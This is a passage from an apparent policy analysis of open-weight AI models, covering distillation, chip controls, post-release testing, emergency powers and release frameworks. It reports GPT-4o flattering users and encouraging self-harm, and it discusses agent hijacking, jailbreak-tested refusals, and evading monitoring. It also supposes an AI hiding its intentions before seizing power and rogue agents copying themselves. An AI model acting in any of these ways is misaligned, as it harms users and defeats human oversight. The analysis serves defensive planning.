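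Some estimates of the compute saved by distillation are very large. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that a distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 86% on a mathematics competition, just above a model that took nearly 60,000 times as much compute to train. That ratio appears to include only the distillation step for the small model. Alibaba trained the base versions of both models on about the same amount of text, so the difference would be closer to threefold, even before counting the teacher's compute.

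Epoch AI looked across a wider range of tasks and judged that distillation probably saves several-fold compute, though not tenfold. The evidence is thin and mixes savings in data with savings in model size. In the formula, if distillation makes each unit of compute go d times as far, the wait becomes

t = ln(C / (d × B)) / ln(g) years.

With a tenfold shortfall, g of 3 and d of 5, the developer waits 7.6 months instead of 2.1 years.

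Running the calculation in reverse gives an estimate of d. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet open-weight models have recently followed closed ones by about five months. For a developer with a tenth of the compute, a five-month wait implies a d of about 6.3. That is consistent with Epoch AI's judgement, but d estimated this way covers everything that helps a follower, including published research, ideas that employees take to new jobs, and tuning towards public benchmarks.

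### The accusations of September 2026

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, and says they extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide where requests came from. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another.

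The public version gives few details that outsiders can check, and some of its dates conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after the first versions of both DeepSeek models, though later versions could have used the data.

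The agencies also say Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 for most of June, Moonshot had roughly three weeks of public access before it released Kimi K3 in mid-July. That might be enough time to improve the last stage of training with this data, but not to build a model from it.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports its argument that distillation is a neutral and common technique, that American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models too, and that Washington wants to protect a monopoly. The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. A foreign ministry spokesperson, who had not read the reports, attributed China's progress to its own scientific strength,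 according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

The two governments agree that distillation itself is legitimate but disagree about access through false accounts, in breach of a provider's terms. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) supports part of the American case. Based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, it found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train models on the output of American ones, partly to offset the shortage of chips.

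### How much of the catch-up it explains

One American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, took the same view in testimony to a House committee, citing Chinese laboratories' original published research.

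Early in 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives MiniMax and Moonshot 150 to 400 billion tokens together. That could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek's share comes to between 1.5 and 4 billion tokens. Lambert regards that share as negligible, but Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into smaller models, so a small campaign aimed at one skill could still matter.

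Lambert nevertheless doubts that distillation is crucial. The best models now learn largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. The attempts have to come from the model being trained, so a developer cannot replace them with another model's answers. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, makes a similar argument from experience at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils. Copied data mostly gives a model a good starting point for reinforcement learning, and the large gains come afterwards. Chinese companies could also get such data by paying experts at home, though this would be slower and more expensive.

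Hacking ability is a partial test of the distillation theory, because filters keep most exploit work out of the answers that a copier can collect. Kimi K3's weak exploit results fit the theory, but GLM-5.3's much stronger ones are harder to explain that way. In April a White House memo claimed that distilled models match the originals only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking skills as an example.

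Distillation therefore probably accounts for some months of the catch-up, and for more in ordinary coding than in the skills that closed developers filter. If stopping distillation halved a follower's effective compute, the delay would be 7.6 months by the formula, with g = 3. The halving is a guess, and developers would look for substitutes for distillation.

### What developers can do about copying

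The three agencies recommend that AI companies look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance, and exchange findings with cloud providers and resellers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers to make the data less useful. But a provider that suspects the wrong customer will give an honest one worse answers without saying so. The advisory also says that copiers already test the data for signs of tampering.

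Another defence is to hide the model's reasoning, as Google did with Gemini after researchers had built on it. *The Distillation Game* found that a student model learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full text, but the summaries still helped noticeably. Hiding the summaries too makes it harder for honest users to check an answer.

There is some evidence that these measures work. One person told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had contributed to GLM-5.5's delay. Lambert still thinks copying through many scattered accounts is almost impossible to prevent, and expects that restricting chips would do more.

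The surest protection against distillation is to keep a model away from the public. If a company sells access only to selected customers, copiers can collect few outputs to train on, but most defenders lose access too. Restricting access for only a few months before a general release helps less than it seems, because copying can begin on the day of that release.

### What limits on compute miss

Smuggling is the most familiar objection. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and using more of them in Thailand. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's head disagreed. In November Singapore confirmed an investigation of Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Jensen Huang resigned as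 Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Anthropic supports the controls but calls smuggling "rampant". Smuggled chips raise B, but tens of thousands of them in one place are hard to hide, so smuggling weakens the controls without making them worthless.

China may also make enough good chips of its own. In April, Epoch AI expected export controls and slow domestic production to keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years, but was much less sure about later years. Planners could reasonably use chip controls to gain time for defences that take a year or two to put in place. A plan that still depends on the controls in the 2030s will work only if Chinese factories still can't make enough good chips.

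Training limits also don't cover the compute used to run a model. A model usually needs about two operations per active parameter for each token. One with 40 billion active parameters would use about 8 × 10^18 FLOP for 100 million tokens, the limit that The Decoder gives for each of Kimi K3's attempts at The Last Ones. That is less than a ten-millionth of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP training run. At Kimi K3's success rate of one in ten, ten more independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. Chip controls are better at limiting this kind of use because they restrict how many copies an attacker can run at once.

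Finally, a FLOP count doesn't measure what a model can do, so compute thresholds are good for deciding whom to test but are a poor substitute for testing. R1 fell below the EU's threshold and competed with o1, which was probably above it. A large model trained on weather data could exceed the threshold and be of no use to criminals. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking without training a new base model, so an official who watched only for new large runs would have missed the improvement.

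### Slowing only the closed developers

American chip controls mainly slow the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models, so they should lengthen the lag between closed and open-weight models. A limit on training compute that only closed developers followed could shorten it.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that safeguards are adequate. The suggested yardstick, The Next Web reported, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the n words of a passage the probabilities p_1 to p_n, its perplexity is

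exp(−(ln p_1 + … + ln p_n) / n),

and a lower figure is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also thought such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3's hacking gains came from that later stage of training, so a perplexity limit might not have caught them.

The effect on warning time depends on how much of the slowdown spreads. Let L be the lag, D the delay that closed developers accept, and e the delay that open-weight developers suffer as a result, because they have less to copy. Open-weight models then reach the capability e months later than they otherwise would, and the new lag is

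L + e − D.

The table shows the result for a lag of five months and a delay of four.

| Delay that spreads to open-weight developers (e) | Public gets the capability | New lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months later | 5 months |
| 2 months | 2 months later | 3 months |
| None | At the same time as before | 1 month |

If the American agencies are right that Chinese companies depend on copying, e will be close to D, so everyone will get the capability later and defenders will keep their full warning. If Lambert is right, e will be small, and the limit will mostly use up the time defenders have to study a closed model. A delay longer than L + e would let an open-weight model arrive first.

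Defenders could still gain from the extra months before the capability exists, provided they already know what to prepare for.

The most direct remedy is to include open-weight developers in the agreement or to slow them by other means. Slowing a developer by four months requires cutting its usable compute by about 30% if g is 3, and by more than half if g is 10. Nobody can set export controls that precisely, and a government that tried would not know for months whether it had cut too little.

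## Planning for dangerous capabilities that arrive undetected

If a dangerous model gets past the limits on compute and release, officials may learn of it only after someone has used it. Planners therefore also need to prepare for models that cross capability thresholds unnoticed.

### How a crossing goes unseen

Often nobody runs the right test before a model is released. When Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it announced coding scores but no results for hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, according to CAISI. The EU requires developers of the largest models to test them, but most governments do not. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, points out that open-weight models get little scrutiny before publication, when it would do the most good.

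A test can also miss a capability because of weak elicitation. *CyberDualEval* (2026) gave open and closed models hacking tasks and recorded 5,614 refusals from the closed ones. In 99.5% of these, the provider's filter had stopped the request or passed it to another model, so a test through a hosted service may mainly measure the filters. Counting every refusal as a failure can also understate what a model can do. In 12 cases that ended in a refusal, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already produced working attack code or a working demonstration of the flaw.

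Test settings also affect which capabilities a tester finds. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the model through its developer's service, with step-by-step reasoning and a filter on, and through a different host running the published weights, with neither. Removing a filter tends to reveal more of what a model can do, but switching off its reasoning tends to hide some of it. A tester who used only the second set-up might therefore miss a dangerous skill and believe that nothing had held the model back.

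Finally, people can improve a model that is already public. Alibaba published the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B in September 2024. A few months later, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues retrained it on 1,000 worked solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The original solved 8 of 30 problems from a mathematics competition, and the retrained version solved 15. When the researchers made the retrained version reason for longer, it solved 17. Nobody testing the model in September could have measured that gain, because the method did not exist yet. A model can gain a dangerous capability in the same way, long after its developer correctly judged it safe.

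### What outsiders learned about GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how much testers can learn about a model after its release. The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own servers, so no outside filter could interfere. They first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that they had set the model up correctly. Then they tested its abilities, its refusals and its resistance to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else.

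| Subject | Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Building attacks | ExploitBench | 21.4% of milestones reached (Mythos Preview: 57.2%) |
| Hacking puzzles | CTF-Archive | 39.3% solved (Mythos Preview: 65.6%) |
| Openly malicious hacking requests | 30 requests, with and without public jailbreaks | Refused most |
| Building attacks step by step | 10 ExploitBench tasks | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set | Answered more often than American models |
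| Agent hijacking | 31 public attacks | None succeeded |

GLM-5.2's safeguards against hacking requests were shallow. The model usually refused when a request stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused the exploit tasks, so an attacker could get help by leaving out the motive.

The assessment could still have missed a dangerous capability. CAISI did not test a copy of GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals removed, although anyone with the weights can make one. In biology, it measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. It therefore could not establish whether the model would help a novice make a pathogen.

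The assessment is dated 8 July, 22 days after the release. The published report gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so outside readers may not have seen it until a month or more after the release. As with GLM-5.3, the delay did little harm only because closed models had shown similar hacking skills first.

### Accepting the risk on purpose

Even an excellent testing programme will miss some dangerous capabilities, so every government accepts some undetected ones. It accepts them through neglect if no office is responsible for finding them and nobody has decided how to respond when one is discovered.

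Accepting the risk that a model will cross a dangerous capability threshold is a deliberate choice when a responsible official has compared the harm the crossing might do with what it would take to prevent it, and has recorded the result. The record should include the capability, the office that monitors for it, and the finding that would reverse the decision. It also needs a review date, because a hacking risk that is acceptable this year may not be next year.

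The American exemption for open-weight models may be a deliberate choice, but it is fully deliberate only if the unpublished framework specifies who will watch these models for a jump in abilities.

### Alexander's case for waiting

The writer Scott Alexander defended a form of deliberate acceptance in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He predicts that open release of the strongest models probably cannot last, but he opposes spending political effort on a ban now.

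**Early harm will be limited.** Criminals will use open-weight models to hack people and may do billions of dollars of damage, but governments will act long before the internet collapses. Bioterrorism worries Alexander more, though he takes comfort that the median attack by a non-state group kills no one. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so at first an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person might kill two.

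**Governments react strongly to a first disaster.** Alexander argues that the public much prefers reacting to a threat over preparing for one, and cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid-19 and the Hugging Face break-in as evidence. He expects the first deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax attack to lead to a ban.

Safety advocates who fought open weights now would use up their goodwill and lose, because the companies that support open weights are powerful and believe in their cause. Alexander would rather advocates state their prediction honestly and save their influence for problems that cannot wait.

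He also thinks supporters of openness have a point, because open weights are the only way for people to own their AI outright. If defenders manage to prevent even the small disasters, society keeps that benefit, and he thinks society loses little by letting them try.

Alexander makes an exception for AI takeover. A superintelligent system planning to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready, so there might be no small disaster to react to. The necessary research could also take years. He therefore supports early action against takeover, though he thinks open-weight models add little to that danger while they remain about six months behind.

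### Whether the premises hold

Terrorism researchers give the first premise some support. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from the CTC at West Point, argues that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable tools to sophisticated ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effects of AI will build up gradually. But a median of zero deaths is a poor guide to the danger when one successful attack could matter more than a hundred failed ones.

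A small attack may also fail to warn anyone. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from a rooftop in Tokyo. Neighbours complained of the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. The authorities learned what the cult had sprayed only after its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

Major attacks have led quickly to new laws before. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Anthrax letters killed five people that autumn, and a bioterrorism law followed the next June. Breaking Defense (2026) predicts that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack would make heavy-handed rules more likely, including restrictions on distributing models.

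Reactions to harm from AI have been much weaker so far. CTC at West Point reports that the group Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. These deaths have not led to a ban on open weights. The attackers might have done the same without AI, and an anthrax attack would probably frighten people more. Even so, the lack of a ban weakens the prediction that two deaths would be enough.

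The Hugging Face break-in is a poor example of a strong reaction to an AI incident. The White House finalised tests of hacking ability a few weeks later, but they were voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), and the president had ordered them before the break-in. Officials responded to the rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn with warnings but no ban.

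Even a fierce reaction would come too late to contain models already published, because attackers would keep their copies and could improve them. Alexander's plan therefore works only if the models already public when the ban takes effect cannot cause a catastrophe, even after years of retraining.

The third premise is a persuasive objection to a general ban, given that more than 270 organisations signed the industry letter, but a weaker objection to smaller steps. The United States made DNA screening compulsory for federal grant holders without waiting for an AI-assisted attack, and both sides of the dispute want stronger defences. Alexander accepts campaigning for policies that are good for other reasons, even if they also restrict open weights. Officials who must act within weeks of a disaster will also need a workable draft written beforehand.

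### The odds of a small disaster coming first

Alexander thinks the strongest objection is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attack between the point where AI doubles the number of deaths an attack causes and the point where it multiplies them by a thousand. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If it does not, he expects hacking alone to get the public's attention.

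A simple model shows how much depends on the two rates. If small attacks happen at random, the chance that at least one comes early enough to be useful is

P = 1 − e^(−a × (W − R)).

- a is the number of attacks per year that do limited harm and that investigators recognise as AI-assisted.
- W is the time in years between the publication of the first open-weight model that doubles an attack's deadliness and the first that multiplies it by a thousand.
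- R is the time in years that governments need to stop further releases after an attack.

The warning time, W, is the time it takes to go from twice as deadly to a thousand times as deadly, which is about nine doublings. If governments' reaction time, R, is longer than W, they have no chance of reacting in time. The table assumes that R is six months.

| Recognised attacks per year | Deadliness doubles every 8 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
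|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 39% | 12% |
| 2 | over 99% | 86% | 39% |

These inputs are invented, and progress will not be smooth. A sudden jump like the one in hacking in April 2026 could skip most of the interval. But the table shows when Alexander's reply works. If deadliness doubles every two months, an increase in recognised attacks from one every two years to two a year would raise the chance of a useful warning from 39% to 86%.

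If attacks stay very rare, the warning will probably not come in time, but the catastrophe may also be a long way off. At 0.1 attacks a year, the average wait for the first is ten years, which is long enough to build most of the slow defences. The worst case is that attacks stay rare while AI progress is fast, then become more frequent once the deadliest models are public.

Governments can influence the reaction time, R, more easily than the other two quantities. In the middle case, with one attack every two years, cutting R from six months to one month would raise the chance from 39% to 51%.

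Alexander's second reply, that hacking will provide the warning, assumes that alarm about one danger will lead to action on another. A wave of cyberattacks might lead to a ban on all strong open-weight models, or equally to rules that restrict hacking skills but not a model's knowledge of virology.

### What a deliberate plan includes

Someone who accepts undetected crossings should at least try to discover them soon afterwards. The first requirement is to test every strong open-weight model within days of its release. CAISI's three weeks for GLM-5.2 covered a broad assessment, and testers could warn defenders sooner by working in stages. One possible timetable is:

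| Time after release | Test | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 3 | Hacking tasks and written biology questions prepared in advance | Whether to warn defenders immediately |
| Days 4 to 14 | Long simulated attacks, and the same questions put to a copy without refusals | Whether to use emergency powers |
| Days 15 to 30 | Retraining for misuse, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss | Whether to speed up slower defences |
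| Later | The same tests with new tools and training methods | Whether an older model has now crossed |

The computing needed for testing is affordable, judging by the low cost of GLM-5.2's attempts at The Last Ones. Testers would also need staff on call and enough reserved hardware to run a very large model on the day it is released. If a developer offers a hosted version first, testers can start before the weights are released, but they may learn less. UK AISI and CAISI could run only selected tests on the hosted Kimi K3, so they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

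Mistakes are less likely when several independent testers examine the same model. The security company Irregular also tested Kimi K3 and found it substantially more reliable on long attacks than earlier open-weight models, though the model completed none of the company's hardest tasks. These findings broadly agree with the two governments' results. Testers will usually find nothing urgent, but their results give them a baseline for recognising a jump in capability. For example, when CAISI examined Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

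Tse and colleagues want developers to test again whenever the training data, later training, tools or form of release changes materially. Governments could apply the same rule to models that are already public. If a model scores m points below a threshold and better tools add r points a month, it will cross after

m / r months.

If a model scores ten points below the threshold for dangerous capability and tools add two points a month, it would reach the threshold in five months. Testers should re-evaluate it well before then, because the monthly rate is a guess.

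The second requirement is incident reporting. No company sees how people use a model on their own machines, so reports have to come from victims, hospitals, laboratories and the police. They should cover failed attempts too. Such reporting might have revealed Aum Shinrikyo's failed attack two years sooner. A useful report includes the model's name, if investigators can identify it, and the help it gave. People will report more if the agency that collects the information cannot use it to punish them for poor security.

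Reports arrive late, however. CTC at West Point notes that criminal cases reflect conduct from months or years earlier, and they include only people the police caught. Governments therefore also need intelligence on misuse as it happens. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar hosted models, since people probably try the same things with downloaded ones. Analysts can also monitor the modified versions that users post publicly and share warnings across the industry. These methods would not reveal a careful attacker who works offline.

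The third requirement is to agree on emergency powers before anyone needs them. The law should specify which finding activates the powers, who may use them and for how long. It could let officials order hosting sites to remove a model, stop cloud companies from offering it, tighten DNA screening and suspend further releases of equally capable models. If the powers expired automatically after, say, 90 days, it would be harder for a frightened government to keep them permanently. Supporters of open weights might accept such a law more readily than a ban, because it would restrict nothing until testers or investigators found a serious danger.

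China already has a general structure for this kind of planning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a national emergency law with four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. A Chinese standards body has also added preventing loss of control to its AI safety principles. But general emergency plans may still leave it unclear who acts when the cause is a downloadable model.

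*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers a checklist that any government could use. It covers whether an emergency plan mentions AI, whether agencies have agreed how to work together, whether they have practised with AI scenarios since 2024, and whether they review incidents. For realistic scenarios, officials could start from Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which contains two imagined attacks and nine falsifiable predictions.

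The last part of the plan is recovery. Hospitals, water companies and local governments need to know how they would keep working if an attack succeeded, and who would pay for repairs. The defences that limit a break-in or an outbreak make recovery easier, but staff still have to practise working with their computers switched off.

### What remains possible once weights are public

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, which the company could not have taken back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Products built on the old version keep its flaws. A correction therefore helps prevent accidents, since most businesses want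 a safe model, but it does little against misuse.

The most useful response is often to block whatever the attacker needs besides the model. If tests show that a model can exploit a certain kind of software flaw, defenders can search for that kind first. If it can help someone get around DNA screening, suppliers can fix the weakness in their screening. Testers should therefore privately give defenders more detail about what the model did than they publish.

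Tracing modified copies of a model can help after a dangerous capability has gone undetected. AISI describes methods for identifying the original model behind a modified copy, and for marking weights so that copies stay recognisable. It compares these methods to fingerprints in a criminal investigation, because people can evade them with some effort but they would still catch some offenders. The main obstacle is getting the sites that distribute models to adopt them. Those sites could also check who downloads the most dangerous models. According to Tse and colleagues, restrictions on use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version, so the sites would have to apply the original model's restrictions to it themselves.

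People disagree about whether a ban on possessing or using a published model is worthwhile. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* compares such a ban to gun control, which has saved lives although some criminals still get guns. The comparison is fair for casual users, who may give up if a model is illegal and hard to find, but weaker for determined ones, because copying a file is far easier than making a gun. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly concludes that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. For very large models, cloud computing is the obvious candidate for such a chokepoint.

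### Loss of control in open-weight models

Loss of control needs separate treatment because the person running the model may intend no harm. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) sets out three levels of severity for loss of control, proposed by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The mildest causes harm without national consequences, the next causes severe damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and the worst is permanent.

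Some AI safety writers argue that nobody has a plan for dangerous capabilities that arrive undetected in open-weight models. Most research on AI control assumes that the operator wants to keep control and will monitor the model, limit its permissions and shut it down if necessary. Anyone can run downloaded weights without those precautions. Tse and colleagues note that even well-meant retraining can weaken a model's safeguards. Some people will also remove controls deliberately. In April 2023 an anonymous developer told ChaosGPT, an AI agent built on OpenAI's models, to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage, but a much stronger agent might.

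The same writers doubt the usual answer, that closed developers will meet the danger first and warn everyone, because a company might keep an alarming result secret and researchers have not agreed on what result should count as alarming. Even after a clear warning, a single developer could publish a dangerous model, so governments would have to agree on worldwide rules before open-weight models caught up with closed ones.

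Alexander replies that if closed developers learn to align their models, those models will have about six months to help people prepare for dangerous open ones. Defenders would also have more and better AI than a rogue system. If open-weight models reach the frontier at the same time as closed ones, the six months disappear, along with much of his reason for treating takeover by open models as a minor concern.

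*Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a rogue model copying itself across the internet would gain little power, and that AI systems inside influential institutions would be better placed to seize it. But the post assumes that open models are a year or two behind. If they seemed likely to catch up, it would support requiring a period in which defenders could use a model before its weights were released. The lag is now a few months, so that condition is close to being met.

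The programmer antirez expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading AI company. The attack on Hugging Face supports this prediction because it came mainly from a model that OpenAI had never released. However, the first accident may not be the worst, and a company can at least shut down a model that runs on its own machines.

Measurements of loss-of-control risk are mildly reassuring. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines a model's harmful motives, dangerous abilities and skill at evading monitoring into one score. The open and closed models tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17, below the level at which loss of control might become possible. Those models included GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.5, and stronger models have since overtaken them. Tse and colleagues say they will add loss of control to their own framework if evidence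 appears that open release makes it worse.

Some plans now exist. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) cites a RAND report on emergency preparedness and Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). But the playbook lets whoever deploys a system decide what it may do and which risks are acceptable. That suits a bank or a ministry, but it offers no protection against a careless operator or one like the developer of ChaosGPT.

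A plan for open-weight models would have to work without the operator's help. Before release, testers would check whether a model can earn money, rent computers and keep copies of itself running unattended. Cloud companies would agree in advance on how to recognise and cut off such a system, and on who may give the order. These steps would not stop a model running on private hardware, though the hardware would limit how many copies it could run. Alexander's own reasoning is also a case against waiting for a small warning, because a capable system that hides its intentions may not give one. Developers should therefore delay publishing the weights of any model that testers find can do these things until defenders have shown they can shut it down.

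## Choosing measures for a lag of six months, six weeks or none

Delaying the release of a model's weights until defenders can shut it down helps only if somebody tests the model and builds the means to shut it down. Most measures depend on other measures in this way, so planners have to choose them together. Several organisations have published schemes for doing so.

### Published schemes for combining measures

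In their framework for frontier open-weight models, Tse and colleagues compare the danger a release creates with the amount society can absorb. They describe the danger in terms of the deployment environment (E), the threat source (T) and the enabling capability (C), and what society can absorb as societal resilience (R). A model crosses the threshold when E, T and C together outpace R. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable next year, once better defences are working.

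| Term | Meaning | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what oversight | Hardly. Anyone can run the weights anywhere, so a developer has to assume unsupervised use. |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Partly. Testers can imitate different attackers, from users of ready-made jailbreaks to teams as well equipped as a developer. Nobody knows how many of each intend harm. |
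| Enabling capability | What the model makes possible without safeguards | Fairly well for hacking, less well for biology |
| Societal resilience | How well society withstands harm and recovers | In pieces, such as patching times or the share of DNA suppliers that screen orders |

These measurements have no common unit, so nobody can subtract a 43-day patching time from a score on a hacking test. Tse and colleagues therefore ask for an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each term. Two competent committees could reach opposite conclusions, and neither could prove the other wrong. Resilience also differs between countries, while published weights reach all of them. A planner can make the comparison easier to check by choosing one attack and comparing the time defenders need to prepare for it with the time they have.

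The judgement places a model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers publish the weights of green models, restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and suspend the release of red ones. Tse and colleagues also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the closed frontier. A model that exceeds the frontier gets the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one that equals it gets standard tests. If the lag is near zero, a few points of measurement error could decide which treatment a model receives, so giving the stricter treatment to models in both groups would be safer.

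Özcan and colleagues, at the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, propose a tiered system that lets developers release a model more openly the more convincingly they show it is safe. Most models would remain free to download. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. Others could use a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can experiment with a model without receiving its weights. Some models might never fit a safe tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

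A regulator could easily check who has access to a model. It would be harder to check which tier the model belongs in, because Özcan and colleagues set no scores and ask AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds. "Demonstrated safety" is also a hard standard to meet, because tests can reveal danger but can't prove its absence. For societal preparedness, they recommend incident-response teams, joint exercises and public education. A government can count these activities, but the count does not show how many attacks would fail. A later article from the Centre for Future Generations proposes judging whether a model is safe to release "under current conditions", which brings the tiers closer to the framework of Tse and colleagues.

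In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open-weight models, asks whether a model is safe and whether the ecosystem around it is ready. It would widen access in stages, including one in which customers can retrain a model while the company keeps the weights. It says it has not settled how to measure readiness or which findings should halt the process. It could release its Inkling models without those answers because testers found them no more dangerous than models people could already download, but the first developer to reach a dangerous capability can't make that argument.

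### One plan at three lags

The plan below covers two capabilities: breaking into a defended company network without human help, and helping novices make a known pathogen. If testers take two weeks to confirm and disclose a capability, and officials then take two months to decide what to do, a six-month lag leaves about 15 weeks for action and a six-week lag leaves none. If officials decide in advance, they have 24 weeks with a six-month lag and four with a six-week lag.

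| Capability and lag | Measures that still have time to act | Measures that must already be in place | Decision to make in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, six months | Searching important software for flaws with the closed model, fixing them and installing the fixes | Vetted defenders, paid maintainers, protection for equipment that nobody can patch | Who gets early access, and who pays for repairs |
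| Hacking, six weeks | Automatic updates, fixes to the most widely used programs, blocking internet access to administrators' controls | All of the above, plus multi-factor authentication and separated networks | Which test result activates emergency patching, and who gives the order |
| Hacking, none | Isolating affected systems, removing the model from hosting sites and clouds, searching for flaws with the model itself | All of the above, plus protected backups and practised recovery | Whether developers must offer a model through their own service before publishing its weights |
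| Biology, six months | Repairing DNA-screening software, checking customers more strictly, moving respirators to hospitals | Compulsory screening, stockpiles, detection networks, prototype vaccines | Which test result delays open release |
| Biology, six weeks | Repairing known gaps in screening, warning hospitals and laboratories | All of the above, with respirators already near the workers | Who may tighten screening without a new law |
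| Biology, none | Possibly some screening repairs while attackers prepare | All of the above | How much to spend on slow defences without a trigger |

Hacking currently belongs in the six-month row, judging by the 2026 estimates from AISI and Barry. The 180-day deadline in an order like CISA's is still longer than 24 weeks, so officials who want to use such an order need to prepare one with shorter deadlines.

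In Project Glasswing, maintainers of open-source software had made fewer than a quarter as many fixes after about six weeks as they had by early September, when GLM-5.3's weights were newly available. With a lag of only six weeks, defenders would have to start with the programs that the most people depend on. Many organisations would still be slow to respond. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, told The Next Web that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

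If there is no lag, defenders can at least download the new model on the same day as attackers. That helps a software company that can search its own code and send out automatic updates, but not an organisation with nobody to run the model. More organisations would benefit if every developer near the frontier had to offer a model as a hosted service for six weeks before publishing its weights, because defenders could then follow the six-week plan.

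The biology rows differ less from one another because most biological defences take longer than six months to build. A biological attacker also still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, a delay that hacking mostly lacks, so suppliers might have some weeks to repair their screening after the weights come out. They should not count on this, because an attacker may have started preparing with an older model.

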